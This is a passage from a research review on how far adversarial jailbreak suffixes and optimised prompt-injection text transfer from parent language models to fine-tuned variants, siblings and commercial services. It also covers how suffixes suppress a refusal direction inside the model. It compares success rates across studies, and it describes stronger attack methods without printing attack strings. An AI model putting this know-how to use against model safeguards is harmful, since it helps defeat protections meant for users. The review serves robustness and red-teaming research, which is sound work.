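| Average | 54.5% | 23.9% | 44% | 55.0% | |

More than half of the suffixes that worked on a parent model stopped working after one light round of fine-tuning. The proportion was about the same on a third set of requests, MaliciousInstruct, where the parents' suffixes averaged 18.1% success on the variants and suffixes made on the variants averaged 40.0%.

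This is a bigger loss than Fei and colleagues saw on mixture-of-experts variants, where GCG suffixes kept three quarters of their effect. The TSR is a stricter measure because it ignores suffixes that fail on the parent but work on the variant, though these are rare. In an earlier version of *One Leak Away*, suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on its variants 25.6% of the time, and on both the parent and the variant 24.4% of the time. The two studies used different models, requests and fine-tuning, and any of these could account for the gap.

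The table is also evidence against the rival explanation from the last section, that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals and makes every attack work better. If that had happened here, searches on the variants should succeed more often than searches on the parents, but the average success rates are 55.0% and 54.5%, and no family differs by more than two points. Most of the old suffixes still fail on the variants, so fine-tuning seems to have changed which suffixes work without making the models much easier or harder to attack.

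### Suffixes from the wrong parent

Tan and colleagues also tested each parent model's suffixes on the variants of all the other parents, again with 100 AdvBench requests. In every case, suffixes from a variant's own parent worked significantly better.

The TSR counts a suffix only if it works on its source model, so a source on which the search often failed can't score well on any target. On AdvBench, the search succeeded on 24% of requests with Llama-2-13B-Chat and on 72% with Baichuan2. Some sources may therefore score low because their suffixes were weak, even if they are closely related to the target. Llama-2-13B-Chat leads on its own variants despite this limit on its score, so its lead there is more convincing than the raw difference suggests.

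The last column of the table gives figures for suffixes from one outside source. These average 10.4% on the seven families left after excluding the variants of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was one of the two source models. On the same seven families, suffixes from the variants' own parents average 23.7%, and a direct search on the variants averages 55.9%. A parent's suffix is therefore a little more than twice as successful as an outside one, and less than half as successful as one made for the variant.

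The outside suffixes are a reasonable control because they work well within their own model family, reaching 38.4% on the Llama-2-7B variants, 13 points more than the parent's own suffixes. They had to work on both the parent and Vicuna-7B version 1.5, a separate fine-tune of Llama 2, which may have eliminated some suffixes that depended on quirks of the parent alone.

The results behind the averages differ widely between families. On the variants of Qwen2.5, the parent's suffixes reached 31.0% and the outside ones 3.0%. On the variants of DeepSeek, the parent's suffixes reached 25.2% and the outside ones 23.6%, and on MaliciousInstruct the outside suffixes did slightly better, 20.4% to 19.0%. Each AdvBench rate for a single variant is based on 100 requests, so the sampling error is eight or nine points for a rate near 25%. If the other two sets are of similar size, the DeepSeek results are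 not evidence of inheritance.

DeepSeek's general vulnerability to attacks does not seem to fully explain why suffixes work on it. AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable prompts, succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5 and 100% with DeepSeek, yet the outside suffixes failed on Qwen2.5's variants.

Llama-2-13B-Chat belongs to the same product line as one of the two outside sources, but it didn't start from that model's weights. The outside suffixes reached 1.2% on its variants, while its own suffixes reached 11.6%. A shared name and a similar training recipe apparently didn't help the outside suffixes transfer.

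A TSR of 24% gives an attacker who knows the parent model and uses only a plain suffix search a modest advantage. Tan and colleagues also tried translating the requests into other languages, which needs no source model. That attack averaged 18.3% on the HarmBench variants, and it did better than the parents' suffixes on the two Llama 2 families combined.

### Do the fine-tuning data matter?

The earlier version of *One Leak Away* lists results by fine-tuning dataset for four of the families, tested on 250 AdvBench requests. Suffixes made on Llama 3 worked on 77 requests with the CodeEvol variant but only 38 with the Dolly variant. On Gemma, the order was reversed, with 41 for CodeEvol and 79 for Dolly. On each of the five Llama 2 variants, suffixes worked on between 68 and 78 requests. Fine-tuning on coding data may disturb the weakness in one model and leave it in place in another, but nobody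 could predict from these figures which models would be affected.

Such rates also differ between the two versions of the paper. On Gemma itself, the plain suffix search succeeded on 29% of AdvBench requests in the earlier version and 64% in the revised one, though both versions describe the same search settings and 100 requests. This difference is larger than most of the differences between families in the table, so the ranking of families isn't very reliable.

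### The guided attack and its mismatched sources

A method guided by signals of transferability reaches an average TSR of 62.6% to 89.0% on the eight families. It learns these signals partly from other fine-tuned variants of the same parent, so the results are better evidence of what a well-equipped attacker can do than of what access to the parent alone allows. When the attacker could also query the target, the average on the Llama-2-7B variants rose only from 69.6% to 79.4%.

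Most of these successes are real. Two annotators read 50 answers from the Alpaca variant of Llama-2-7B-Chat that the judge, a language model following HarmBench's instructions, had counted as harmful. They found specific harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete content in the other 13, none of which was gibberish. If the same proportion held for all the successes on that variant, its TSR of 69% would fall to about 51% under a judge that required specific harmful content. No one did the same check for the plain suffixes, or for answers that the judge had counted as harmless.

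In the earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on knowing the target's parent, and their results seemed to support this. Against the five variants of Llama-2-7B-Chat, prompts made with Llama-2-7B-Chat itself had a TSR between 54% and 69%, while prompts made with any of five other models, including Llama-2-13B-Chat, had a TSR between 0% and 4%.

In the revised version, some prompts made on models other than the target's parent still have success rates above 60%. That is as high as some of the results for prompts made on the parent, and much higher than any average for plain suffixes made on the parent. The target can't have inherited whatever these prompts exploit from the model used to make them.

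The most likely explanation is that the prompts changed. Tan and colleagues revised the search between the two versions, and its prompts now score as fairly natural text on an automatic measure of fluency. A readable prompt can persuade or misdirect the model, as handwritten jailbreaks do, so it should depend less on one model's weights than a string of gibberish does. AutoDAN's results on HarmBench fit this explanation. Its readable prompts succeeded on 62.4% of requests with the parents and 39.1% with the variants, so they kept 63% of their success, while plain suffixes kept 44%. This support is only indirect, because the AutoDAN runs did not include mismatched parents.

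A high TSR for the guided attack is therefore weak evidence of inheritance unless it comes with a mismatched control from the same version of the method. The plain suffixes are a better test, even though their success rates are lower.

### LoRA, preference tuning, quantisation and longer training

Tan and colleagues used the guided attack to test several ways companies adapt models besides a single pass of full fine-tuning. Their baseline was full fine-tuning on Alpaca, where the TSR ranged from 62% to 83% across the eight parent models.

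With LoRA, which freezes the original weights, the range was 66% to 85%. The added matrices had about 0.06% as many parameters as the full model, so these variants should be very close to their parents. Even so, the attack carried over to them only slightly better than to fully fine-tuned variants. A single pass of full fine-tuning at a low learning rate may not take a model much further from its parent than LoRA does.

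For preference tuning, the Alpaca variants were trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The TSR then ranged from 54% to 76%, seven or eight points lower at each end than before. The training included a common penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which also limits how much of the inherited weakness the training could remove. Xu and Belguith's universal suffix lost far more on notux, the preference-tuned Mixtral, where it produced only 29% of the rise it produced on the source. But notux was trained by a different method, direct preference optimisation, and the two attacks have little in common.

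Quantisation rounds a trained model's weights to lower numerical precision to save memory, without training it further. The attack still worked on variants run at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision, which is unsurprising if rounding barely changes how the model behaves.

Learning rate and training length are the settings most likely to matter, because they control how far a variant moves from its parent. Tan and colleagues varied both on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca, and found no systematic change in the TSR. The format of the training examples also made little difference, with a TSR of 69% for Alpaca's format and 73% for Dolly's. Fine-tuning the same parent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, gave 65%.

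The attack also works between sibling variants of the same parent. Tan and colleagues made prompts on one of the five Llama-2-7B variants, tried them on the other four, and found a moderate TSR for every target. An attacker might therefore be able to use any public model descended from the parent instead of the parent itself.

The average TSR was lower for variants of the two 70-billion-weight models, at 59.2% for Llama 2 and 54.8% for Llama 3, than for variants of TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), at 78.0%, and Qwen2 (1.5 billion), at 80.0%. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight models only with LoRA because of the cost, and acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that scale could give a different result.

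All of these tests used the guided attack, and none included a mismatched source. They show that a model remains vulnerable after most ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, but not how much of that vulnerability is inherited from the parent. Testing the plain suffixes on the LoRA and preference-tuned variants, including one set from an unrelated model, would have been more informative.

### Earlier evidence from images and text classifiers

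Researchers first saw this kind of inheritance in image classifiers, which were commonly trained on a large collection of images and then fine-tuned for a narrower task. According to Tan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that images slightly altered to fool the original network also fooled its fine-tuned versions, and did so more often than images altered to fool other networks.

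Two studies from 2022 offered a reason why fine-tuned image networks might inherit the weakness: their early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, change little during fine-tuning, so an alteration aimed at those layers should still work afterward. This idea did not carry over well to language models. Tan and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its five variants layer by layer and could not identify a group of layers that had clearly stayed the same. When they adapted the early-layer method to suffixes, it averaged a TSR of 7.4% on HarmBench. It also averaged only 17.4% on the parents, so the attack was already weak and the low TSR is little evidence about inheritance.

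For text, Xu and Wang found in 2024 that adversarial strings made on a pretrained model kept working after others had fine-tuned it as a classifier. Any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, but a jailbreak must get the variant both to drop its refusal and to write a coherent harmful answer.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images along with text, so an attacker can hide the adversarial pattern in a picture. This gives the attacker much finer control, because pixels can change by tiny amounts while a suffix can change only by whole tokens. Such attacks might therefore fit the source model too closely and transfer badly.

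*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same setting as *One Leak Away* and reports that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base model. Images that jailbreak the base model often fail after full fine-tuning, but an attacker can still exploit the inherited weaknesses by simulating the changes fine-tuning might bring while building the image. The method also adds text that steers the model towards an answer, which makes it harder to tell how much of the success comes from the inherited flaw in the model's vision.

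Tan and colleagues tried a version of this method on text, adding random noise inside the parent model during the suffix search. This raised the average TSR on HarmBench from 23.9% for plain suffixes to 26.1%. The TSR rose from 16.2% to 32.8% on Gemma but fell on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This was not a fair test of the original method, because they added the noise to the last layer of a language model instead of to an image encoder.

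*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested universal image jailbreaks, single images meant to work with many harmful requests. The images transferred partially, and only when the model they were built against was "highly similar" to the target. The researchers then took nine such models and, for each target, built images against one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved significantly at each step for nearly every target. With eight source models, the answers scored close to the maximum for harmfulness and helpfulness.

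The exception was a model trained in two stages. Images built against all eight of its close relatives had no effect on it.

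## Where within a family does transfer weaken or fail?

Transfer within a family is weakest when the target has had thorough safety training of its own, or when it shares little with the source except a developer. Results across model sizes are mixed. The strongest evidence against reliable transfer comes from *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), in which 63 suffixes did not transfer consistently, even between two sizes of Llama 2.

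### Sixty-three suffixes on thirteen models

Meade and colleagues used 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They made three suffixes on each source, either a single model or a small group of models. The searches and the transfer tests used the same 25 AdvBench requests, so the suffixes did not have to work on new requests. They report the rise over the baseline, scored by Llama-Guard, and count any fall as zero. On a sample of 256 answers, Llama-Guard's agreement with human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

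Six of the models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference tuning for safety. Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco models, the sources Zou and colleagues used in 2023, produced average rises close to zero on all six. Some of these suffixes worked on models without preference tuning, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but OpenChat-3.5 was resistant. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, gave similarly uneven results.

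Overfitting to the source model during these searches, which ran longer than the 2023 ones, does not seem to explain the lack of transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues had seen transfer decline late in one search, but Meade and colleagues still found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat when they repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its shorter search, its phrase-list judge and 388 new requests. The original study had not reported transfer results for that model. On Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, the repeated experiment gave similar results to the original.

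They conclude only that transfer is inconsistent, by which they mean that suffixes from one source fail on most other models. They accept that there may be suffixes that transfer to preference-tuned models.

### Two sizes of Llama 2

Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and suffixes made on the 13B model failed on the 7B model. Neither result is a clean test of whether suffixes transfer between siblings, because even a direct search could hardly jailbreak the 13B model. This made it a difficult target for suffixes from the 7B model. It also meant that the suffixes made on the 13B model had almost no effect to carry over. On the 13B model itself, those three suffixes raised attack success by an average of only 4.0 percentage points, and two of them produced no harmful answers.

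*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that a jailbreak's strength on the source model is one of two predictors of transfer, so the weak 13B suffixes would have been poor candidates for transfer to any model.

The dense-model experiments in *One Leak Away* are better evidence that little transfers between the 7B and 13B sizes. Tan and colleagues made suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together. These suffixes almost never worked on variants of the 13B model, even though a direct search on those variants succeeded on more than a quarter of requests.

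The weights give a reason to expect less transfer between sizes than from a parent to its variant. Write the variant's weights as θ + Δ, where θ is the parent's weights and Δ the change made by fine-tuning. Let m(x, θ) be the margin by which a request with its suffix, x, tips the parent into complying. If Δ is small,

m(x, θ + Δ) ≈ m(x, θ) + Δ · ∇_θ m(x, θ).

A suffix that works on the parent model with some margin will keep working after fine-tuning unless fine-tuning removes more than that margin. This argument doesn't extend to two separately trained sizes, because no weight update Δ turns one model into the other, and a direction in one model's activations has no built-in counterpart in the other's.

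The two sizes use the same tokenizer and similar training data and safety methods. Any transfer between them must come from similarities in what they learned. Those similarities can be enough, as they were for transfer from Vicuna-7B to the larger Vicuna models, which had no preference tuning of their own.

### A shared checkpoint with different safety training

The 13 models and the extra ones that Meade and colleagues trained include several siblings in the strict sense, although the paper does not analyse them that way. Three of the extra models started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, as Llama-2-7B-Chat did. One was trained on answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, another on general instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and the third on data that a language model generated under a few written guidelines.

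All three refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-tuned models. But when they were attacked directly, the attack success rate rose by 40 points or more early in the search, when it had not yet risen at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first model is the most informative case because it started from the same weights as Llama-2-7B-Chat and was trained on that model's answers, yet it learned to refuse plain requests without becoming similarly robust to the attack.

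The transfer tests also included these siblings among the sources, along with Vicuna-7B, another fine-tune of Llama 2. For each target, Meade and colleagues picked the source whose suffixes transferred best. Even those suffixes had almost no success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the model with the 2,000 safety examples was easy to attack with suffixes from other models. Sharing a checkpoint was evidently not enough for suffixes to transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had the more thorough safety training.

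The Starling models give a similar result for successive releases. Starling-7B-α and Starling-7B-β are the same size, and both descend from Mistral-7B by way of OpenChat. Suffixes from every source transferred to β barely or not at all. In one sample, a request for help with stealing carried a suffix from α, and β began agreeably but then gave advice on how to avoid theft.

Meade and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the difference between preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning, but their one controlled comparison doesn't support this. They trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data by each method, and the version trained by direct preference optimisation was as easy to attack as the fine-tuned one. They suggest that the model may have been too small or the data insufficient. But the amount of safety work may matter more than the training method. It also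 differed between the released preference-tuned models and the others, and several of the preference-tuned models had been extensively tested by people trying to break them.

### Larger models in the Qwen3 family

Prompt injection tests suggest that strings can transfer between model sizes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and succeeds if the agent carries it out. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used the GCG search to wrap such instructions in optimised text. They optimised the text on Qwen3-4B and tried it unchanged on three larger Qwen3 models, two of which were mixture-of-experts models. Some of the text was universal, meaning it had to work for many tasks, and some was tailored to a single task.

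| Model | Universal text | Tailored text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 47.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 29.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 22.3% | 21.7% |

The universal text kept 76% of its success rate on the 32B model, while the tailored text kept 40%, even though its task was easier. Perhaps text that has to work for many tasks relies less on the details of any one prompt or of the source model. If the same holds for jailbreaks, studies that use a separate suffix for each request may underestimate how well universal suffixes transfer.

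The table doesn't show how often a plain injected instruction, with no optimised text, succeeds on the larger models. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four task areas, 20% in another and almost never in the other two. Hofer and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are easier to hijack, so the plain instruction may account for an unknown part of the success on the larger models. On the other hand, they kept only cases where the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which inflates that model's success rate and makes the drop look larger.

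Outside the family, the same text succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the universal version reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These commercial models have their own defences, so comparing with open models of similar strength from other developers would better test whether the family relation helped.

In a recent study, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but they attacked each model directly and did not test transfer. The three models also each came from a different developer, so differences in safety training could explain the whole trend.

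### Public services from the same developer

Fei and colleagues tested more distant relatives by making attack text on six open mixture-of-experts models and sending each model's text to a commercial service from the same developer. For example, they sent text made on DeepSeek-MoE-16B to DeepSeek-Chat-V3, which is about forty times as large, and text made on the 2023 Mixtral to a Mistral model from December 2025. The services can differ from the source models in size, number of layers, number of experts, safety training and hidden instructions, and some may filter inputs or outputs. The study lists Phi-4 as a mixture-of-experts service, but Phi-4 is a dense model with no router.

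The study used the same attacks on the source models and on fine-tuned variants, so the three levels of kinship can be compared directly. These are average success rates on AdvBench over the six families:

| Attack | Source model | Fine-tuned variant | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| GCG suffix | 31% | 29% | 0% |
| Misrouter prefix | 43% | 38% | 4% |
| FFA (handwritten) | 36% | 47% | 35% |
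| Misrouter + FFA | 60% | 69% | 42% |

GCG suffixes did slightly worse than plain requests on the services, perhaps because the gibberish spoiled answers that would otherwise have been harmful. The Misrouter prefix, which targets the router, raised success by 40 points on the source models but by less than 3 points on the services.

The services were not much harder to jailbreak in general. FFA, which uses nothing from the source model, did about as well on them as on the source models. On DeepSeek-Chat-V3, FFA succeeded on 96% of requests and GCG on none, although GCG had succeeded on 48% with the source model. A filter against gibberish can't easily explain GCG's failure, because FFA's success rate was still 96% with the Misrouter prefix added. The distance between the two models is a more likely reason, at least for this service.

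Zero success on Qwen-Plus was to be expected, since neither GCG nor Misrouter had worked to speak of on its Qwen3 source.

In tests by Fei and colleagues, the transferred prefix added about 5 points to average success on the services. Over both sets of requests, FFA alone averages about 35%, and Misrouter combined with FFA averages about 40%. Much of the gain comes from GPT-4o mini, where the prefix added 16 points on AdvBench and nothing on StrongREJECT. The paper's headline rise from 20.8% to 39.7% is not evidence of strong transfer within a family, because it compares the combination with the average of four other attacks, including GCG at nearly zero.

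### Variants with extra safety training

None of these studies tests a universal text suffix from a parent model on an ordinary variant given more safety training. The closest result, from *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, involves images and versions of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B fine-tuned on examples meant to strengthen refusals. Ordinary adversarial images made on the original model had a 0% success rate when this training updated the whole model or the part that processes images.

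Retraining the image-processing part on almost any data could stop an adversarial image from working, so the safety examples may not be the cause. A control with the same amount of training on harmless examples would separate the two effects. For text, *Snare* (2026) reports near-zero transfer in both directions between base models and versions with LoRA adapters trained as a defence.

### Ordering the siblings

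The table below orders the relationships roughly from most transfer to least, based on how much of the attack's effect on the source model carried over to the other model. The studies measure this share differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Target's relation to the source | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned variant | About 75% on mixture-of-experts models (Fei and colleagues); 44% on dense models (Tan and colleagues) |
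| Preference-tuned variant | All of a weak attack (Fei and colleagues) or 29% of a strong one (Xu and Belguith), both on notux |
| Same size, separate post-training or release | 72% and 39% on two Qwen3 models (Xu and Belguith); almost none on Llama-2-7B-Chat (Meade and colleagues) |
| Different size | 47% to 76% within Qwen3, for universal prompt injections (Hofer and colleagues); almost none within Llama 2 (Meade and colleagues) |
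| Public service from the same developer | About 7% for Misrouter, none for GCG (Fei and colleagues) |
| Variant trained to resist attack | Almost none (*Snare*) |

A model with a LoRA adapter keeps all its parent's weights, so if transfer depended only on kinship, the last row would be near the top. Its place at the bottom suggests that the purpose of the extra training can matter more than how many of the parent's weights are kept. The wide ranges in the middle rows also suggest this, since the near-zero results there come from Llama 2 chat models, which had unusually thorough safety training for their time.

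Most of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they tested different relationships between models. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary tasks and tried the original model's suffixes on the result. Meade and colleagues did not test this, so both sets of findings can be true. The moderate transfer to preference-tuned variants is also consistent with the failures on Llama 2 and Gemma. In Xu and Belguith's test, Notux still answered 24% of harmful requests without any suffix, so its preference tuning had not made it especially safe.

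*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the other results. It reports high success for suffixes made on Llama 2 or Vicuna and tried unchanged on other open models and GPT-3.5. Its search method is different and may find better suffixes. Most of its tests are between families, though, so they would not settle how much being in the same family helps transfer.

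It is still unclear how model size affects transfer, because the Qwen3 and Llama 2 experiments use different models, different kinds of attack and different definitions of success. An injected instruction to send an email doesn't have to overcome a refusal to write something harmful, and safety training may protect against one kind of attack much better than the other. Testing a jailbreak suffix from Qwen3-4B on Qwen3-32B, with a baseline and a suffix from an unrelated model for comparison, would show whether the difference comes from the model family or the attack.

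## What does a universal suffix change inside a model?

A universal suffix weakens an internal signal that goes with refusal, apparently by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. Suffixes that weaken the signal more tend to work on more requests. If a sibling model inherits the same signal, the suffix could plausibly work on it in the same way. Researchers have tested parts of this account by intervening inside models, but mostly on small models and with suffixes from one search method.

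### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces an activation for every token, and later layers build on it. In chat models, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's text and mark the end of the request and the start of the answer. The model processes these tokens last before generating a response, so researchers examine their activations for signs that it will refuse.

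Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations at these tokens over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests).

Every layer and template token gives a different r, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

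They then intervened in two ways. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation x with

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, which leaves x with no component along r̂. To add it, they added r to the activations at one layer. They did this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Without the direction, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. With it added, they refused harmless ones. One model, asked about the benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

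The system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also affects refusals. On HarmBench, Llama-2-7B-Chat without the refusal direction gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but to 22.6% with its default one. For the 13B version, the figures were 61.0% and 6.9%. The system prompt made much less difference to the Qwen models. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording alone doesn't explain the gap.

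Arditi and colleagues also examined a single adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B-Chat. For plain harmful requests, the activation at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix of the same length hardly changed this. With the adversarial suffix, the activation looked like that of a harmless request. This observation doesn't establish that the change in activation is what stops the refusal. A direct test would add the refusal direction back while the suffix is present and check whether the model refuses again.

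### Later work finds more than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones of them. A cone is the set of all sums λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with no negative λ, where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cones they found controls refusal. They also found separate refusal directions that are unaffected by interventions on the others. A suffix could therefore suppress the averaged direction and leave other refusal directions intact.

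Refusals for different reasons also have different directions inside the model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles) was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, at similar rates. Removing them had more selective effects. When the safety direction was removed, refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

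A model's representation of harm also seems to be partly separate from its refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This may explain the apparent conflict between Arditi and colleagues' result and an earlier study they mention, in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

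Readable jailbreaks work differently from gibberish suffixes, so findings about the suffixes may not apply to them. In *HARC* (2026), a role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal in place, while an attack that rewrote the request to look more innocent lowered only the harmfulness signal. The two signals were separate only at some layers.

### Universal suffixes from a single request

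If refusal depends on a common mechanism, a search on one request might find a suffix that disables that mechanism for many requests. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that this sometimes happens. They made one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tried every suffix on all 50. With Llama 2, 34% of the suffixes worked on the request they were made for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. With Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

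This comparison favors the best suffix, because it was chosen by its score on the same 50 requests. On Llama 3 it succeeded on only nine of them, so luck could account for much of that result. But selection can't explain why suffixes did better on average over all 50 requests than on the requests they came from.

They offer several reasons for this odd result. The search is noisy, and ten runs from different random starts gave suffixes of very different strength. Some source requests also produced stronger suffixes than others over repeated runs. Finally, the search may be bad at solving the problem any one request poses, so a suffix from a different request has a better chance of working.

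Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were strongly universal. Huang and colleagues suspected that these switch off the refusal mechanism itself, while the others only push the model towards a particular opening phrase. They tested this with a search that also favours suffixes that suppress the refusal direction. On Llama 3, this search raised the success rate on individual requests from 2% to 58%, or to 50% without a second change they had made to it. This is good evidence that suppressing the direction helps, but it doesn't prove that the strongly universal suffixes from the ordinary search work the same way.

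The result also affects how to interpret studies that build a separate suffix for each request, as Tan and colleagues did for dense models, because some of those suffixes may have been universal without anyone testing for it.

### Three measurements and an example

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the refusal-direction account on a much larger pool of suffixes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They describe each pair of request p and suffix s with three numbers. Let a(p) be the activation at the end of the prompt for the plain request, let a(p, s) be the activation with the suffix added, and let v be the refusal direction.

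Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction:

c = a(p) · v.

The suffix push is how far the suffix reduces that value:

Δ = a(p) · v − a(p, s) · v.

The orthogonal shift is the size of the change at right angles to v:

δ = ‖a⊥(p, s) − a⊥(p)‖, where a⊥ = a − ((a · v) / ‖v‖²) v.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but an invented model with two can show how these quantities interact. Let v = (1, 0), so the first coordinate is the refusal signal and the second represents everything else. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 4, and a suffix adds (−4, +2) to every activation.

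| Request | c | Without the suffix | With the suffix | Outcome with the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | (6, 1) | (2, 3) | Complies |
| B | 7 | (7, 3) | (3, 5) | Complies |
| C | 10 | (10, 2) | (6, 4) | Refuses |

The push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 2 in all three cases. The suffix works on A and B but fails on C, which starts too far inside the refusal region. A different suffix that changed the activations by (−1, +10) would move them much farther, but the model would still refuse all three requests.

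The outcome depends on c − Δ, the refusal signal that remains. Suppose a fine-tuned sibling kept the same geometry but refused when this signal exceeded 2.5 instead of 4. The original suffix would still work on A, with 2 remaining, but would now fail on B, with 3 remaining. Transfer can therefore be partial even when the refusal direction is unchanged.

In a real model, the push varies from request to request and there is no sharp threshold, so we need statistical tests to find out whether the three numbers still predict success.

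### What predicts success on a new request

Ball and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 trials per model. A language model judged the answers. A research assistant checked 2,000 of them and agreed with the judge on 98.65%.

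They analysed the trials with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the probability of success as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), with z = β₀ + β₁c + β₂Δ + β₃δ + u + w.

The term u adjusts for each request, and w adjusts for each suffix and the request it came from, because some requests are easy and some suffixes strong for reasons the three predictors don't capture. The full version also has terms for pairs of predictors, whose effects were mostly small. The predictors are standardized, so each coefficient is the change in z when that predictor rises by one standard deviation. The table shows each predictor's coefficient when it is the only one in the model ("alone") and when all three are included ("joint"); "n.s." means not statistically significant.

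| Predictor | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
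| Variation explained by the predictors, joint | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The suffix push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. On Llama 2, its coefficient of 3.61 multiplies the odds of success by about 37. Because the starting probability is so low, this raises the probability of success only from about 0.06% to 2% for a typical request and suffix with average values of everything else.

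Refusal connectivity is harder to interpret. In the joint statistical model, higher connectivity is associated with lower success on three of the four language models. This fits the example, because a request that starts further inside the refusal region must be moved further to leave it. But on its own, connectivity predicts success only on Vicuna, perhaps because strong suffixes move every request to about the same point, wherever it started. The test is also weaker than 990,000 trials would suggest, because connectivity is measured per request and there were only 100 requests.

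The orthogonal shift looks important when considered alone. After controlling for the push, it looks much less important, and its effect reverses sign on two language models. Suffixes that push hard also tend to move activations in other directions, so most of the shift's apparent effect seems to come from the push.

Similarity in meaning between two requests weakly predicts whether a suffix made for one will work on the other. A suffix made for a request about fraud, for example, is only slightly more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons. The coefficients for semantic similarity range from 0.04 to 0.65, and it never explains more than 5% of the variation. Similarity measured with the model's own activations was a somewhat better predictor than similarity measured with a separate text-comparison model.

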